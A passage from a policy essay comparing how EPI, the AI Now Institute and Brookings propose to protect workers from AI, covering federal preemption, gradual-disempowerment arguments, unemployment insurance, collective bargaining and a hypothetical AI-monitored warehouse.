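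Supporters of preemption say that differing state laws make it hard to build and sell AI nationally. In January 2026, a coalition led by the free-market group Americans for Prosperity asked Congress to override certain state laws temporarily while working on a lasting framework. The coalition argued in *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) that companies need "a single, predictable standard" and that fragmented rules threaten national security. Complying with many different laws is a real cost, especially for small companies, but temporary preemption could last a long time if Congress fails to agree on a replacement. The April signers pointed out that the Senate had not considered a comprehensive AI bill in the nearly two years since a bipartisan group published its plan for one.

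By June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. More than 130 groups urged congressional leaders to reject it, saying it would ban states from regulating AI, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). A letter opposing the bill, posted by Check My Ads, also called for federal minimum standards that states could exceed. Its signers included two unions from the April coalition and the AI Now Institute, a research group that is critical of the AI industry and had not signed in April.

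The alliance is easy to maintain while Congress offers little in return for overriding state AI laws. It could split over a bill that overrode all of those laws but set strict rules for the most powerful models. Some safety groups might accept that trade, while unions would lose state protections against surveillance and automated firing.

### What happens if employers no longer need workers

EPI's remedies assume that employers need workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could end that need and lead to catastrophe without a sudden takeover.

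They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Institutions also depend on people to do the work, pay the taxes and serve in the army. If AI does nearly all work better and more cheaply, that dependence disappears, and people lose much of their power to steer institutions on purpose. A company can ignore a strike if AI can replace the strikers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Companies that hold back for ethical reasons lose business to those that don't.

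Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare this future to countries that depend on oil. Governments funded by natural resources have little financial reason to invest in their people, and some fail to. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Oman's rulers spent the money on public services, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, a small circle around the president kept the money, and the infant mortality rate was still 109 per thousand births in 2010.

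In the earlier monitoring example, a firm had to pay $25 an hour to secure full effort. If an AI system could do the same work for $5 an hour, the firm would have no reason to pay a person $25. A union could preserve that wage only by keeping the AI out, and competitors without a union could then undercut the firm. Full-employment policy would also be less effective, because extra spending would mostly pay for more AI instead of more workers. Social insurance would hold up better, since it depends on tax revenue and votes. EPI's economists conceded much of this in their 2017 endnote.

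*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment, points out that such scenarios depend on the strong assumption that AI progress will be uninterrupted. AI companies need investors, customers and reliable electricity, which a society that was breaking down might not supply.

Some AI researchers want the safety field to take up labor questions long before that point. *Position: AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that safety "cannot be divorced from labor market dynamics and economic justice." That view is much closer to EPI's than a focus on extinction alone.

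### Would redistributing ownership be enough?

At the webinar, EPI's economists considered what should happen if they were wrong about AI's "normality" and AI greatly devalued labor. In that case, the owners of AI, or of the businesses it made more productive, would gain while everyone else lost. The conclusion in the notes is that "ownership has to be redistributed."

On incomes, Korinek (2022) similarly concluded that if wages fell sharply, avoiding "mass misery" would require either widely shared ownership of capital or public benefits. Either would provide income that doesn't depend on demand for a person's labor.

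The redistribution needed could be manageable if AI made the economy much larger. In an economy slightly more than twice as large, labor's share of income could fall from 60 to 28 percent without reducing workers' total pay, according to Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026). The same arithmetic applies if full automation raises an economy's output from $100 to $214 and eliminates the $60 it had paid in wages. All income would then go to owners, so former workers would need to own 28 percent of the capital to receive $60 again, or 60 percent to share fully in the growth.

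The politics look harder. EPI has argued for decades that power determines who gets the gains from growth. By that reasoning, taking ownership from the people who had it would require power at a time when strikes no longer worked. Voters could still force the change, but they would face the richest owners in history. The April signers were already complaining about the industry's lobbying while workers still had most of their leverage.

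Norway shows that a democracy can share this kind of wealth. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine credit the strong institutions Norway had before it found oil, and doubt that many countries could copy its success. But they also cite research that countries with fairly high levels of democracy avoided the political damage oil did elsewhere. On that evidence, an established democracy like the United States has a better chance than their argument suggests. The research also implies that the institutions have to be in place early, but EPI's notes do not say when or how ownership would change hands.

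Ownership would also not address part of what the safety writers fear. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people live comfortably on investment income or public benefits while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. Spreading voting shares widely would keep a few rich people from controlling everything, but it would help less if AI systems worked too fast and on too large a scale for any owner to supervise.

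### Is AI a normal technology?

The best-known case against such scenarios comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. They expect change to be slow because companies need time to turn new models into useful products and reorganize work around them. According to the summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, they also expect people to stay in charge and a growing share of jobs to consist of controlling AI. If they are right, employers will still need workers, who can still bargain.

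The essay also supports EPI's priorities. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would backfire if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In that case, they reason, its harms would resemble those of earlier technologies under capitalism, "such as inequality." EPI's webinar notes use the word "normality" but do not cite the essay.

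The view may postpone full automation without ruling it out. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, took Narayanan's comments to mean that AI could gradually replace people in much of what they do over the next few decades. In July 2026, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through self-improving AI (AI as Normal Technology, *What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026).

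Workers have a reason to seek ownership now, even if full automation is unlikely, because nobody knows whether such a break will come. A union can demand shares or a board seat while a strike still costs the employer money. Such terms would be much harder to win later if the safety writers are right. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, workers have decades to win them but still lose little by starting early.

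## How do EPI's policies compare with those of AI Now and Brookings?

EPI's detailed proposals would strengthen unions, improve unemployment insurance and keep unemployment low. Since 2024 it has also proposed several rules specific to AI, but it has no detailed plan for redistributing ownership of AI. The AI Now Institute focuses on technology companies rather than employers in general. Brookings, a large Washington think tank, has published conflicting recommendations from different authors. EPI rarely discusses either organization in its work on AI, so these contrasts come mostly from comparing documents.

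### From almost no AI policy to a playbook

In March 2024, Bivens and Zipperer wrote that "very little AI-specific labor market policy" would do much for workers. They approved of AI clauses in union contracts, because each workplace has its own problems with a new tool, but thought national policymakers could do almost nothing to solve those problems directly.

In September 2024, Oakford, Bivens and McNicholas proposed a three-part program for Congress in *Federal AI legislation*. The first part would expand collective bargaining. The second would remove the barriers that AI creates to workers having a say, and would strengthen employment protections. The third would make it easier for workers to leave a bad employer.

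EPI accepted AI-specific rules if they either removed an obstacle that AI creates to workers' voice or gave workers a protection that would outlast current technology. Its model was the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal minimum wage and overtime law of 1938. Congress considered listing the arrangements employers might use to escape that law, such as piece work and work done off the premises, but instead chose a broad definition of employment that could also cover arrangements nobody had thought of yet.

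In November 2024, EPI, the Center for American Progress, the National Employment Law Project and the Congressional Progressive Caucus Center turned the pillars into a list of requests in EPI's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*. The four groups asked Congress to ban AI-assisted firing and discipline without human involvement, and to guarantee workers a warning and a chance to correct faulty data. They also called for a ban on invasive surveillance, including facial and emotion recognition and the monitoring of union activity.

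The firing rule largely meets EPI's conditions, since a right to correct the record would be useful against any automated system. The ban on emotion recognition meets them less well because it names a technique, much as the rejected list of 1938 named devices. An employer could switch to guessing workers' moods from their typing speed. A general rule that employers need a good reason to fire someone would come closer to what EPI's economists recommended, because it would also protect workers from an arbitrary human manager.

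EPI's May 2026 webinar added the token tax in answer to a question about how to put a check on AI companies, so the tax may have been an option more than a commitment. Notes from the Economic Policy Institute also suggest requiring data center companies to leave the local power grid or water system better off. Yet the same notes criticize the policy debate for producing "tailored and AI-specific interventions," and a token tax is clearly AI-specific.

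The effect of such a tax depends on how much cheaper the AI is than the worker. In the earlier example, an AI system did a $25-an-hour job for $5. Even if tokens were the system's only cost, the tax would have to be 400 percent to erase the difference. If the system cost $24 an hour, a tax of about 4 percent would be enough. A modest tax would therefore mainly discourage automation that saves little money, the kind Acemoglu and Restrepo blame for displacing workers without adding much output. But it would fall as heavily on software that helps a nurse as on software that monitors a truck driver.

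### What the playbook would do

EPI began publishing its "pro-worker AI policy playbook" on October 21, 2026, with partners that had led the April letter to Congress. The first brief, *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, covers unemployment insurance. It recommends larger and longer benefits, wider and more uniform eligibility, delivery designed around workers' needs, better data to support people looking for work, and changes to employers' incentives.

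States generally charge an employer a higher payroll tax when more of its former workers collect unemployment benefits. This discourages layoffs, but it also gives the employer a reason to fight claims. The Economic Policy Institute's *Executive summary* of its 2021 reform plan says the system turns employers into workers' adversaries. The plan would have paid for all benefits from a single federal tax.

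Two days after the October brief, Senator Ron Wyden and other Democrats introduced a bill with similar proposals. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that the bill would set federal minimum standards and cover more kinds of workers. Benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5 percent, compared with the current standard of up to 26.

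An extension tied to the unemployment rate suits a recession better than it suits the damage AI seems to have done so far. Unemployment would have to more than double from its November 2026 level before the 52 weeks applied, and AI could eliminate most of the jobs in several occupations without causing that. Researchers have found the clearest signs of AI's effect in weaker hiring of young people, but regular benefits depend on past earnings, which excludes most graduates looking for a first job. Wider eligibility could help them only if it covered people with little or no work history.

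Better unemployment benefits are also meant to raise bargaining power by letting laid-off workers hold out for a decent offer. They do less for workers who want to quit, because states generally refuse benefits to people who leave without good cause. EPI's proposals on cheaper health care and retirement security matter more for those workers, since they reduce what a person gives up by leaving.

The October brief cautions that a separate program for people who lose their jobs to AI would need eligibility criteria that are difficult to set, and that Congress might not renew the program. Both worries are reasonable. A worker might have to show that AI caused the layoff, and AI-washing would make that harder to judge. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers who lost jobs to imports, stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022 because Congress had let its authorization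 lapse.

Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* supports longer and larger benefits but notes that the system "was never meant to respond to large, prolonged labor market disruptions." EPI relies on full-employment policy to keep disruptions from becoming prolonged.

The second brief, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, came out on November 30. Its main legislative request is the PRO Act, a bill to make organizing easier. According to Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever*, the bill would ban meetings that workers must attend to hear their employer's views on unions, help the National Labor Relations Board protect organizers from retaliation, and expose companies and their officers to civil penalties.

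None of this mentions AI, but it is relevant because a company with a recognized union has to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions. According to the brief, unions have already won limits on surveillance and protections against displacement this way. Employers can still make some basic business decisions without bargaining, and a company might argue that adopting AI is one of them. That is presumably why the 2024 recommendations included a call for Congress to clarify workers' right to bargain about AI.

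EPI has added to its position more than it has changed it. Longer benefits would help someone who lost a job to AI, imports or a recession, and EPI wanted both these benefits and the PRO Act before it wrote about AI at length. In 2024 its economists worried that alarm about AI would distract from these reforms, and in 2026 EPI is using the alarm to promote them. The main change came in November 2024, when EPI asked Congress to forbid particular uses of AI at work, eight months after Bivens and Zipperer had advised against such intervention. EPI's partners may have had some influence, but even they ranked the bans second. In EPI's *Worker-centered policy recommendations in an era of AI*, David Madland of the Center for American Progress called for more transparency and a ban on abusive practices, but "most importantly" for collective bargaining.

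### AI Now's different target

Like EPI, AI Now writes about power. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* examines technology companies' control over infrastructure, markets and the direction of AI. In EPI's trucking example, the powerful party is the company that installs the monitoring device, whereas AI Now focuses on the firms that build the models and own the data centers.

The AI Now Institute's *Protect the Public from AI Data Center-Fueled Economic Collapse* warns that companies building AI data centers are taking on record debt to meet projected demand that has little to do with demonstrated need. It also criticizes circular deals, in which AI companies invest in and buy from one another. For example, if a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales even though no outside customer has paid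 for any AI. If customers don't appear, both companies lose money, and AI Now fears that the losses would spread to pension funds, retirement savings and life insurance.

Bivens was less worried about a financial crisis because AI companies were paying for most of their investment out of profits, but this is now less reassuring. By October 2026 the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Bivens has a plan for the recession that might follow a crash, while AI Now worries about the debts that could cause the crash.

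Each approach has limits. A union contract at one company cannot control who owns the leading models or how many data centers get built. Weakening the largest technology companies would not by itself raise anyone's pay, and it could lower wages if more competition made worker surveillance software cheaper.

### Several answers from Brookings

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies into four groups. "Brakes" slow automation to buy time. In 2025, for example, Illinois prohibited using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. "Steers" influence the choices of employers and workers. New York lawmakers, for instance, have proposed taxing companies that replace people or withholding subsidies from those companies. "Buffers" such as unemployment insurance and retraining reduce the harm to people who lose work. "Shifts" change the role of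 paid work, for example through a shorter work week or a public wealth fund.

EPI's program consists mostly of buffers and stronger unions. The Brookings report favors both, but as two items on a long list, and is more willing than EPI to use rules about AI. It describes existing limits on automated scheduling and other algorithmic decisions as useful models, and says older forms of labor regulation may need bolder rethinking.

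Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* calls for "targeted, adaptive workforce policy rather than sweeping intervention" because it expects AI's effects to be uneven. Its position differs from EPI's partly because the two are discussing different kinds of targeting. EPI objects to policies that target a particular tool, because employers can find another. Targeting the people or places hit hardest avoids that problem, though someone still has to decide who qualifies. Another Brookings proposal, Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, could face the same difficulty if benefits depended on proving that AI was the cause.

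The sharpest intellectual contrast comes from three economists, two of whom EPI has argued with for years. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson wrote the Hamilton Project's *Building pro-worker AI* (2026) for an economic policy program at Brookings. They define a technology as pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable, and sort technologies into five types:

- tools that make workers better at their present tasks
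- tools that make machines better at theirs
- automation, which moves tasks from people to machines
- tools that let people do work that used to need another field's expertise
- technologies that create new tasks for people

They consider only the last type clearly good for workers and only automation clearly bad. The other three can go either way.

They think companies invest too little in pro-worker tools, partly because automation looks more profitable and partly because the AI field is preoccupied with building machines that exceed all human abilities. Their nine recommendations include taxing hiring and software purchases more evenly, offering prizes for useful inventions, and giving workers a formal say. They would also loosen occupational licensing so that more people could do expert work with AI's help. That is in tension with the Illinois laws that the June report welcomes as brakes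 on AI, since those laws reserve work for human professionals.

EPI's economists would probably reply that making workers more valuable doesn't necessarily raise their pay. If a new tool raises what a worker produces from $30 an hour to $40, an employer with power over wages has to share the extra $10 only if the worker has a union or a better offer elsewhere. But a union can bargain only over tools that companies have built or are willing to build, and if most investment goes into automation, the union may end up negotiating severance, so the two programs would work better together than alone.

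| | Problem named | Who holds the power | Main remedy | View of AI-specific rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPI | Workers lack bargaining power | Employers | Unions, social insurance and low unemployment | Secondary, though it supports some bans and has raised a token tax |
| AI Now | A few companies control AI, and their spending endangers the public | Technology companies | Checks on their control of infrastructure, markets and AI's direction | Favorable; it backed federal minimums that states could exceed |
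| Brookings | Uneven disruption, or too little AI that helps workers | Employers and AI developers, through their choices | Varies by author, from a mix of four strategies to steering innovation | Divided between broad and narrowly targeted measures |
| Frontier labs | Fast displacement and unequally shared gains | Seldom their main theme, though Amodei warns of concentrated wealth and power | Public wealth funds or accounts, and better benefits | Open to some, including taxes on automation; Anthropic would tie stronger measures to unemployment |

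### One warehouse, three approaches

A hypothetical warehouse with 1,500 workers adopts AI for scheduling and monitoring. Handheld scanners record how many packages each person handles and how long they pause between scans. Software turns the data into quotas, recommends discipline for people who miss them, and assigns shifts.

The physical risks of such work are well documented. Oakford and colleagues cite a National Employment Law Project analysis of Amazon's safety records, which found that about 1 in 15 employees suffered an injury each year serious enough to be officially recorded. At that rate, the imaginary warehouse would have about 100 injuries a year. The law project directly blames intensive surveillance, automated discipline and changing quotas. EPI's economists are more careful, saying that the way companies use the technology "is associated with severe injuries." Warehouse work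 was more dangerous than average long before AI.

EPI would start with a union, whose contract could limit the quotas, guarantee rest breaks and give workers a way to appeal. The best evidence that this works comes from call centers, where researchers found that union activity was associated with less emotional exhaustion and with monitoring used more for training than for punishment. Unionized call centers may differ from others in other ways, so the finding doesn't prove that unions caused these differences. EPI would also require the company to report its monitoring publicly, so that unions and researchers, not just individual employees, could use the information. Under its ban on automated firing, a human supervisor would have to decide whether to dismiss a worker for missing a quota. Low unemployment would let workers leave for a better warehouse.

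Extrapolated to the warehouse, AI Now's approach would focus on who supplies the software, what happens to the workers' data, and whether the warehouse could switch suppliers. At an ordinary warehouse, these questions relate only indirectly to the daily pace of work. The connection is much more direct at Amazon, because it is both a huge warehouse employer and one of the companies that dominate AI infrastructure.

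Under the Brookings proposals, a brake might require the company to assess the software's effects before using it, or limit automated scheduling. A buffer would support and retrain workers displaced by robots. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson would ask what kind of technology the warehouse had bought. A system that trained workers to diagnose and repair the robots would create new, more skilled tasks, whereas software that only sets their pace teaches them nothing. However, their proposals would take years to affect what is on the market, and a worker with an injured back needs a lower quota this month.

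### What if workers can't get a union?

Just under 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to a union, according to the Brookings report. An earlier Brookings study found that workers whose jobs are more exposed to AI are less likely to be union members, and called this "the great mismatch." Union membership, EPI's preferred remedy, is therefore weakest in the occupations where AI could bring the most change. EPI's president, Heidi Shierholz, has made a case for tripling union membership, according to an EPI listing. If the private-sector rate tripled, more than four in five private-sector workers would still not belong to a union.

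The law has not been moving in EPI's direction either. Oakford and colleagues concede that the PRO Act has "languished in Congress for far too long." Winning a union vote also doesn't guarantee a contract. Workers at an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island voted for a union in 2022 and still had no contract in September 2024. Congress has a narrower bill to speed up first contracts, but the Center for American Progress, based on Canadian experience, expects it would raise private-sector union membership only slightly.

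EPI answers that membership is low partly because employers spend more than $1.5 billion a year on avoiding unions. That spending is a reason to change the law, but it also shows how well financed the opposition to changing it will be.

Its more practical answer is sectoral bargaining, in which one agreement sets standards for a whole industry. Workers at our imaginary warehouse could then gain limits on quotas without first winning a vote there, and a competitor could not undercut the warehouse by driving its own staff harder. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* also finds that high union membership is sometimes not enough during technological change and that sectoral bargaining can help. The PRO Act does not include sectoral bargaining, so another law would be needed. Illinois recently created a version for rideshare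 drivers, but states have more freedom there because federal labor law generally excludes independent contractors. That law covers most warehouse workers because they are employees.

That leaves the ability to quit, which Oakford and colleagues call the greatest bargaining chip that nonunion workers have. It needs no new labor law, because the Federal Reserve and Congress can already keep unemployment low. But low unemployment is not enough when hiring is as slow as it was in 2026, because workers can't easily threaten to leave if few other employers are hiring.

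California, Minnesota, New York and Washington have passed laws on warehouse quotas. These rules are narrow, and employers may well find ways around some of them, but for most warehouse workers in those states they are the only part of this agenda that has taken effect.
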